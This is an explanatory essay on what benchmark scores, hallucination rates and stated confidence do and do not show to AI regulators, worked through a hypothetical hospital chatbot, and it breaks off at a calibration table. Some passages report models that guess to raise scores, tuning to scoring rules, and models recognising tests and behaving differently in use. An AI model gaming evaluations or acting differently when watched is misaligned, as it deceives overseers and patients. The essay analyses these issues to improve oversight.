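# Regulatory oversight of AI: benchmark scores and safety, confidence and truth

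## What a test score, an error rate and a confident answer tell a regulator

Regulatory oversight of AI is the rules, tests and inspections that public authorities use to decide whether an AI system may be sold or used, and on what conditions. Much of the work falls to bodies that existed long before AI, such as medicines agencies, aviation authorities, consumer protection offices and courts. Many of the products that now come before them are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text, which produces answers, summaries and documents. The makers often support their case with a test score, an error rate, or the system's own statement of how sure it is.

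A hypothetical hospital chatbot answers questions from doctors and nurses about their patients, using the patient's record and what the model learned in training. Its maker wants permission to sell it and reports that it answered 950 of 1,000 questions correctly on a medical exam, a score of 95%. Nobody disputes the score, but the regulator still has to decide what it can conclude from it.

Strictly, the score shows only that the chatbot answered 950 of the 1,000 exam questions correctly. The exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar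 questions). If the 1,000 questions are a random draw from that population, sampling error alone gives a range of about 93.6% to 96.4% for the chatbot's generalized accuracy. With the same score on 100 questions, the range would be roughly 91% to 99%. Even the wider population contains only exam questions, so it excludes a night nurse's query about a patient with four illnesses and an incomplete record.

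Benchmarks are still useful to a regulator. They are easy to repeat and put the same questions to every product, and a failing score would be a good reason to stop an application without further review. NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A score is a poor basis for certification mainly when people take it as evidence of a quality the test did not measure. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the check to three questions: what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

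### Hallucinations, omissions and abstentions

The missing 5% also needs a closer look, because "wrong" covers several kinds of failure.

A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or that the system's source material does not support. If a chatbot gives too high a maximum dose for a drug, the statement is false. If it summarises a patient's record and adds that the patient has given up smoking, when the record does not mention smoking, the statement is unsupported. This counts as a hallucination even if it is true, because the doctor will take it as coming from the record. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows earlier researchers in calling the first kind a factuality error and the second a faithfulness error. The difference matters to a regulator because an inspector can find a wrong dose with a reference book but needs the patient's record to find the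 invented remark about smoking.

An omission occurs when a system leaves out relevant information that it had. For example, a chatbot lists five of a patient's six medicines but leaves out the blood thinner. It is also an omission when the chatbot wrongly says it cannot answer, such as when it reports having no information on allergies although the record contains a penicillin allergy. A multiple-choice exam can detect almost no omissions because the question supplies all the options.

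Abstention means declining to answer instead of guessing. A system should abstain when its answer would be wrong, but not when it has the information it needs to answer. A chatbot that declined every question would never hallucinate but would be useless, so a low hallucination rate means little unless the maker also reports how often the system declined.

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of units checked, so it depends heavily on the unit. Suppose reviewers check 100 summaries of ten sentences each and find ten hallucinations, each in a different summary. The rate is 1% of sentences and 10% of summaries. Both figures are correct, but a vendor will probably advertise the smaller one. A 95% test score also does not imply a hallucination rate of 5%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that automatic scoring by exact match can mark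 a valid answer wrong because the answer key does not list it.

A language model can write like a specialist and still be wrong, because training to predict text rewards plausible continuations. In an example from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a good predictor gives weight to both "sandwich" and "salad" after the word "tuna". For a patient's date of birth, many continuations are equally plausible but only one is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that such errors are worst for arbitrary facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling does have patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model that has had only this first stage of training to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday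 questions. One leading model of 2025, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Later training can reduce such errors, though most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so favour guessing. Fluency comes from learning patterns in language, so a reader cannot use it to tell a fact the model has learned from one it has made up.

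### Four claims behind one number

A company that presents the 95% score may be making, or allowing the regulator to infer, any of four claims:

- The chatbot scored well on this test.
- It is usually right in this use.
- Its errors do little harm.
- Users can rely on its stated confidence.

The exam result shows only that the chatbot did well on the exam. Each of the other claims about a product needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false.

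*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest loss in performance came between testing the models and having people use them. The study gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name the conditions that might be involved and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had the help of one of three LLMs, while a control group used whatever they would normally use. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only about 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants also missed much of what the models suggested, and fewer than 34.5% of their final answers named a relevant condition, a worse result than the control group's. Scores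 on matching exam questions did not predict how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

The models in that study date from 2024, and its participants were lay people, not hospital staff. Newer models would surely do better on the scenarios alone, but an exam cannot show whether their users would do better too. An average score also hides how consistent a model is. Two of Bean's participants described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words; one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Researchers at Princeton University, who drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, have urged NIST to treat reliability as an aim of evaluation in its own right, though they describe their findings as preliminary.

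Even an accurate error rate for the real use doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A chatbot that made 50 trivial errors in 1,000 answers would have a worse error rate than one that made five, even if one of those five was a tenfold overdose. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure harm directly. They took 100 cases from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists, and had physicians rate thousands of possible actions by the harm that would result from taking or omitting them. In tests between April and June 2026, the recommendations of 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which multiple-choice exams are least able to detect.

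Those percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete, and the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer merely implied it. Wu and colleagues also found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested. In a randomised trial with 101 physicians, those with an AI assistant wrote better plans than those without, although they left out many of the assistant's good suggestions. The study is therefore evidence against inferring safety from an exam score, and against regulators treating refusal as harmless. It also shows that benchmarks can be designed to assess harm.

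Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the chatbot marks 200 answers "90% sure" and about 180 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. An accurate chatbot can still be poorly calibrated, for example if it is right 95% of the time but always says "99% sure". Always saying "95% sure" would make it perfectly calibrated, but neither figure would help the nurse find the one answer in twenty that she ought to check. She needs the confidence to be lower on the answers that are more often wrong. A regulator should therefore ask for the share of correct answers at each level of stated confidence, not for an average.

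People respond to an AI's confidence whether or not it indicates that the answer is correct. In a sample of 30 conversations, Bean and colleagues found a participant who justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may grow as systems improve, because a doctor who has seen 200 good answers has less reason to check the next one carefully.

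### What a test without errors proves

Suppose the maker comes back with better evidence. It has run the chatbot on 100 realistic cases, and reviewers found no dangerous errors. The chatbot's true rate of dangerous errors could still be above zero.

Let p be the true chance of a dangerous error in a single case. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. To find it, set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for p:

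(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a chatbot makes no dangerous errors in 100 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3%. A chatbot with a 3% error rate would still get through 100 cases without a dangerous error about once in twenty attempts. If it makes none in 1,000 cases, the bound is about 0.3%. In a hospital where staff ask 10,000 questions a month, the first result is compatible with up to 300 dangerous errors a month, and the second with up to 30. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 cases without a dangerous error.

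Medicine has used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who reported series of operations without deaths or complications. They credited the statistician Hanley and gave 3/n as a good approximation of the bound for n above 30. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, so a maker can fairly object if a regulator quotes 3% as an observed rate.

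The maker also has to defend the assumptions behind the arithmetic. The trials must resemble real use, with the same mix of patients, questions and users; otherwise the bound applies only to the test cases. The trials must also be independent. Wu's benchmark has 1,100 items, but these are 100 cases plus ten variants of each, so completing them all without an error would count as fewer than 1,100 independent trials. The reviewers must catch the errors; if they notice only half, the bound for 100 cases doubles to 6%. The product must stay the same, since a new version of the underlying model may fail where the old one did not.

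### Where a regulator can act

A regulator can step in before a product is sold, during supervised use, while monitoring it on the market, or after it causes harm. The evidence improves at each later stage, but the public bears more of the risk while that evidence accumulates.

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no rules. The paper grades risk by how independently a product acts and how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. Formal policy may be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

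Before a device goes on sale, no patient has been exposed to it, and the regulator can refuse permission or demand more tests. But the regulator sees only how the device performs in situations the maker can set up. The FDA is considering a combination of benchmarks and "clinical confirmation", which could mean trials on past patients' data or a full clinical study, depending on the risk. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency would evaluate the finished device and not the language model alone. The agency also concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual method of testing a representative sample. For the hospital chatbot, an exam score for the language model alone would not be enough, because the hospital is also buying the software that searches the records and the screen on which the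 nurse reads the answer.

Supervised use lets the regulator gather trials from real use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one form, shadow deployment, in which the product runs in a live workflow without affecting patient care. If the chatbot answered 3,000 real questions this way and reviewers found no dangerous error, the bound on the rate of such errors would fall to 0.1%. But shadow deployment cannot reveal automation bias as long as staff do not act on the answers. To detect that bias, people have to use the product while someone checks the results. The FDA's TEMPO pilot comes closer to ordinary use. MedTech Dive reports that it lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale.

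Monitoring after sale, or post-market surveillance, can detect errors too rare for any affordable trial to find, as well as changes in the product itself. The FDA's suggestions include repeating the benchmarks at intervals and having clinicians review samples of output. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a product in exchange for stronger monitoring later. A good argument for this exchange is that few makers will run 30,000 supervised cases before their first sale. The argument against it is that patients bear the errors until monitoring finds them, which will happen only if somebody compares the output with the record. A regulator that accepts the exchange needs the power and the willingness to withdraw the product.

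After a product causes harm, authorities can order a recall or impose a penalty, and courts can award damages. In the United States, much of this rests on consumer protection, competition and sectoral rules, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes as a flexible patchwork without coherent safeguards against hallucination. At this stage, nobody has to predict how the product will behave, but someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the product. An invented dose is at least visible on a screen, but if the chatbot left out the penicillin allergy, the patient's family may never learn that the record contained it.

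## The review of 445 benchmarks and what a test score can certify

Benchmark scores are attractive evidence because regulators can get them before anyone is harmed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the growing use of benchmarks in regulation, and European law already refers to them. How much a score proves depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A history exam in very small print, for example, would partly measure eyesight.

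In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team led from the University of Oxford reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how carefully researchers design them. The team found at least one weakness in nearly every article. Bean also led the study in which lay people consulted chatbots about medical scenarios.

### How the reviewers chose the benchmarks and what they found

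The team began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small LLM, screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

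For each article, an expert answered 21 questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims based on its results. For example, GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly.

| What the reviewers looked for | How often they found it |
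|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| A definition that experts contest | 47.8% of the definitions |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% of benchmarks |
| Exact-match scoring for at least some answers | 81.3% |
| Evidence that the test measures the ability | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

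Researchers define some terms, such as "harmlessness", in different ways, so two benchmarks of harmlessness can give the same chatbot opposite results even if neither contains a mistake.

Few of the reviewed benchmarks use statistical tests, which affects every comparison between products. Suppose one hospital chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 exam questions correctly and a rival answers 940. If each had answered a separate random set of questions, the margin of error on that one-point difference would be about two points either way, so the rival could easily be the better product. If both answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question can narrow the margin, but that requires the individual results as well as the two scores.

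Many designers also used whatever questions were easy to get. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on such questions, and another 27% relied on them in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers.

The review covers only leading academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release themselves and those in specialist journals, which a medicines regulator may well see. Its experts coded what the articles reported and did not test whether the scores predicted performance in use. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people coded the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately. The percentages are therefore approximate, but no plausible correction would raise the 16% figure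 enough to make the practice common.

### GPQA and the claim of graduate-level reasoning

Even a well-made test can be used to support a claim that is too broad. GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, has 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% of them correctly. Some developers have presented high scores as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning.

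Stanford HAI used GPQA to illustrate its three questions. A GPQA score is good evidence if a company claims only that its model accurately answers multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A company needs more evidence to claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across the specialised sciences, because GPQA contains no engineering or medicine and no open-ended questions. The benchmark falls well short of supporting a claim that the model has a general ability to reason that carries over to problems outside science.

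The brief rates each match on five kinds of validity and describes these ratings as subjective. Content validity is whether the test covers all the relevant cases, criterion validity is whether it agrees with an accepted standard, and construct validity is whether it measures the ability itself and not, say, skill at taking tests. External validity is whether the result carries over to other settings, and consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on it. To support the broadest claim, a company could show that GPQA scores track results on real graduate exams and on reasoning tasks outside science.

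*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how statistics can help show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. Scores on benchmarks of the same ability should correlate with one another (what psychologists call convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models that did well on GPQA also did well on logic puzzles, but not especially well on tests of pure recall, the case for a general reasoning ability would be stronger.

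A claim can be true even though the test offered for it does not prove it. Current models have given much better evidence of advanced reasoning than any multiple-choice exam could. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress made with AI on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. But neither GPQA nor a mathematical proof shows that a chatbot will find the penicillin allergy in a patient's record.

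### How a good score can mislead

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. It can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, because developers train on huge collections of web pages and people discuss test questions online. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, they found a good part of the question's wording together with the correct answer.

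A question on the web may not be in a model's training data, so the researchers also tested whether six models had memorised the questions. They hid one of the wrong answer options, told the model which option was right, and asked it to restore the hidden text. Someone who only knew the subject would not usually know the wording of a wrong option. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases. Some wrong options are easy to guess, so not all of these cases show memorisation. The researchers estimated that memorisation raised test scores by about four percentage points, but they used a formula rather than a direct comparison. All six models are also old.

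The same researchers studied sensitivity to wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that each described its key terms indirectly, while the knowledge required and the correct answer stayed the same. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Two models lost almost 15 points and GPT-4o lost nothing, perhaps partly because it wrote the new versions. With so few questions these figures are rough, but the check is easy to run. A regulator could ask any maker to run it, since nurses do not phrase their questions the way examiners do.

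A score based on single attempts can also hide inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

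The team built the benchmark from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, so these figures do not estimate error rates in ordinary use. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result matters more for a product that reads scanned charts than for one that handles only text. But some loss of consistency follows from arithmetic alone. If a chatbot has an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row right 54% of the time. A nurse who asks it 20 questions a shift will get at least one wrong answer on almost half of her shifts.

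She can't tell from the average how bad that answer will be. Benchmark scores can improve steadily while rare, severe errors remain, and a test of a few hundred questions may include none that would trigger such an error. Something that works in tests may also fail in real use, as a safeguard in the medical note-taker TORTUS did in clinics.

The pressure to score well weakens the evidence further. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists turning performance into an explicit target as a strength of benchmarks, and for research it often is. But suppose a maker builds 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 95% or 96% by luck alone. The maker can submit that version without lying, and may not know that the score is inflated. Real versions of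 a product share many of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller. Makers can also tune a product to the scoring rule, for example by having it guess instead of abstaining. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so they may behave differently in use.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A regulator worried about harm could ask for a safety benchmark instead of an exam. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability and calculated the single scale along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' order on this scale with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order on both, and 0% would mean no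 relation.

For MT-Bench, in which an LLM grades conversations by standards meant to match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it was 62.1%. Tests of general capability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two measures of "alignment" looked much like capability tests and lacked discriminant validity. A company could train a larger model, see its safety score rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the title calls "safetywashing".

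This evidence is older, and both benchmarks reward answers that people like, which is a loose idea of safety. Systems may also have become safer even if a benchmark correlates highly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, and a hospital chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is safer. Mistaking capability for safety does the most damage where greater capability makes the harm worse, such as help with building a weapon. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability.

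*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader review, compared 210 safety benchmarks with the methods of safety engineering, which describes a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It found that 81% of the benchmarks covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 79% used pass or fail as the main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and the designers of just 14 gave a principled reason for their levels. It also found that 68% tested the model on single exchanges, although many harms develop over a conversation.

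Even with a sound failure rate, estimating the likelihood of harm requires knowing how often the situation arises. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to 2% of test questions about children's doses. A general hospital where staff ask 50 such questions a month would get one unsafe answer a month, while a children's hospital where they ask 5,000 would get 100. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend combining failure rates with data on real use. They also suggest treating the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the real risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That seems right for tests of ordinary requests, but a benchmark of deliberate attacks could overstate the risk among staff who aren't trying to trick the system.

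Their case study is AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Yu and colleagues praise its coverage and its openness about whose rules it applies. Its main measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests, and one result, a refusal rate of 89%, is reported without a margin of error. Refusal is a reasonable goal when someone asks for help with a crime, but the refusal rate would be a poor measure of a hospital chatbot's safety, since Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing can also cause severe harm.

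*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores benchmarks on how far people can rely on them for decisions. Its method, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 countermeasures. Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, which the researchers set by judgement. A benchmark earns points when its designers reduce either figure. For example, developers with unlimited access to a test can rerun it until they pass, a failure with a severity of 0.8. MLCommons, an industry consortium, restricts access to its safety benchmark AILuminate, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points.

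All 26 benchmarks the team scored had significant risks in at least one of five areas. Most were weakest in longevity, meaning how long a score stays informative after the benchmark comes out. GPQA got 5 out of 100 for longevity, and AIR 2024 got 4. AILuminate got the highest score, 75, but some of BenchRisk's creators had also helped create AILuminate. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they agreed only moderately, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

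The longevity scores are low because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can check and repeat the work, which also lets developers train models on them. A regulator needs questions that no applicant has seen. As a compromise, Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of the questions in their own benchmark.

### The argument that no benchmark can certify an AI system

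Designers can fix many of these faults by keeping questions secret, varying the wording and grading errors by severity. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that no repair would be enough, because a benchmark of any size cannot certify a system built with deep learning. Deep learning, the method behind LLMs, adjusts billions of numbers during training until the output fits the data.

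They start from the premise that regulation by testing needs a causal theory to connect the test with later performance. If a car withstands a crash at 50 km/h, engineers can infer that it will withstand one at 30 km/h, because force equals mass times acceleration and the slower car undergoes a smaller deceleration. In a drug trial, researchers know from pharmacology that body weight affects the right dose, so they include patients of different weights and apply the results to similar patients later. The theory can be imperfect, as long as it is the best that science has at the time.

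They then argue that deep learning has no such theory. Nobody decides in advance which features of a question will determine the model's answer, and the model can learn any pattern that works in the training data. One model that answered questions about images tended to answer "yes" when the question contained "Do you see a". Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy and a regulator who checks that it refuses dangerous requests. By chance, every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A toy that refused whenever a child said "help" would get a perfect score, but it would give bomb instructions to a child who asked without saying "help".

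They conclude from these premises that regulators cannot select a representative test, because regulators do not know what the test should represent. For uses where a malfunction would have grave consequences, they would require a human to oversee and be accountable for every decision, however well the system scored. For uses with acceptable risks, they propose warning labels like those on cigarettes.

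Drug regulation challenges the first premise more than Stanovsky and colleagues allow. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody has fully explained how it works. Trials can show that a drug helps without explaining why, because researchers assign patients to treatment at random and compare the groups. The 95% upper bound of 3/n likewise needs no theory of how errors arise, though the test cases must resemble later use. Stanovsky and colleagues could rightly answer that someone still needs a theory to judge which patients resemble which, but a regulator of chatbots can often avoid the problem by drawing a random sample from real use.

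In their own example, a random sample of what children say to the toy would soon expose the rule about "help", because the toy would refuse every child who asked for help with homework. Sampling would be much less likely to find the dangerous failure. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none. The regulator then has to invent dangerous requests. The lack of a theory is a serious obstacle here, because whether the invented requests cover what matters depends on how the model distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones, which nobody knows.

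A sample of last year's questions also supports no conclusion about requests that people only start making after the test. Human biology changes little from year to year, but people find new uses for a chatbot within weeks, and some deliberately search for requests that defeat its safeguards.

Stanovsky and colleagues also consider the proposal to build benchmarks from real interactions. They reply that developers will keep adjusting their models until they pass, as with the 20 versions, even when the questions are hidden. This is a strong objection to any test that applicants can take repeatedly. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by using a fresh sample for each application and allowing only one attempt, much as a drug company has to recruit new patients for a new trial.

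So their argument shows that a benchmark cannot guarantee safe answers to every possible request, a standard that no drug meets either. It does not rule out using tests to estimate how often a system fails in a defined and stable use. Their remedy of human oversight has a similar limit because, as they acknowledge, automation bias can turn the overseer into a "rubber stamp".

### Ranking products and approving one

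Defenders of benchmarks also reply that a test can rank systems correctly even when its scores are wrong. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites evidence from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. In 2019 researchers built a new set of test images using the same method as the original. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had ranked highest on the old test still ranked highest on the new one. Someone using the old scores could have chosen the best model but would have badly underestimated its error rate.

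If one developer has trained its model on questions like those in the test and another has not, the first developer's model may rank higher without being better. Rankings also lose their meaning when most products score near the maximum, and Koyejo cites research that found this in close to half of widely used benchmarks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system approved based on such a test may have abilities and risks quite different from those its score implies.

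Even a reliable ranking would not settle the regulator's main question, whether a product is safe enough to use, since the safest of five chatbots may still be too dangerous. Koyejo, who also co-wrote the Stanford brief, points out that a company in doubt about a benchmark can run a pilot with its own staff before committing. A company that misreads a score during development wastes some of its own time and money, but when a regulator misreads one in approving a product, the harm falls on patients who had no part in the decision. Applicants will also work towards whatever pass mark the rules contain.

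A ranking can still help with approval when one of the ranked products has a reliable record. If a hospital has used a chatbot for two years and kept a good record of its errors, a new version that does better on an unseen, realistic test is probably no worse in that hospital. The record must come from use in which the chatbot's answers were checked, because a benchmark score leaves the older version's actual performance as uncertain as the new one's.

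## Scoring rules that reward confident guessing

One model can outrank another simply because it guesses more often. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

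o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when only right answers count, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both models date from 2025, and the example favours the newer one. But the problem is general, because an accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the remaining questions a model got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

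OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* described the ideal as many right answers with as few wrong ones as possible, and the benchmark records whether each answer is correct, incorrect or not attempted. People who compile scoreboards later keep only the accuracy, so readers can't tell wrong answers from unattempted questions.

### Why training leaves errors and tests preserve them

Kalai and colleagues explain the errors of a newly trained model by comparing two tasks, writing a statement and judging one. Suppose a tester takes a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and sorts them by the probability the model gives to each. Statements above a certain probability count as true and the rest as false. Kalai and colleagues prove that the two error rates are linked:

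share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − two corrections

If 10% of the pile is sorted wrongly, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false, before two corrections. The first is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which for a birthday is only 1/364. The second measures the model's miscalibration. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes this close to zero, because a model predicts text less well when its probabilities are systematically too high or too low.

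Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, probably because LLMs receive text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and declined everything else would never hallucinate. After pretraining, developers can also train an LLM to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that so many models still guess because of the way people test them.

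Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has an LLM grade each answer from 1 to 10, so a model can get some credit for admitting it doesn't know, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. A developer who picks the best-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

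The proof concerns incentives and does not measure how many hallucinations the tests cause. The SimpleQA example also suggests the incentives are weaker than the argument implies. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to decline half the questions while the scoreboards still gave no credit for declining, so a developer can reduce guessing if it accepts a slightly lower score.

### A penalty for wrong answers

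As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 points on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 95% chance earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Ordinary scoring is the case t = 0, where a wrong answer costs nothing.

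With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51. This would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, whereas o4-mini leads when only correct answers count.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions: testers should state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer, and they should build it into the benchmarks developers already care about. Without a stated threshold, it is unclear whether the tester would want an answer from a model with a 60% chance of being right. A separate hallucination test would do little to discourage guessing if dozens of better-known tests still rewarded it.

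A tester can also ask the same questions at several thresholds. As t rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model should decline more often and make fewer errors. At 0.9, at least 90% of the answers it still gives should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It suits a regulator well because the tester needs only the model's answers, not access to its workings.

Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for a general benchmark, since the harm depends on the application and its users. This is easier for a regulator, who knows the product's intended purpose (the use its manufacturer declares). If experts judge that a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for questions about doses should be 0.99. For questions about visiting hours, 0.5 might be enough. These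 weights are matters of judgement, but so is the decision in ordinary scoring not to penalise errors.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a tester groups a system's answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. Suppose the hospital chatbot gives these results on 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
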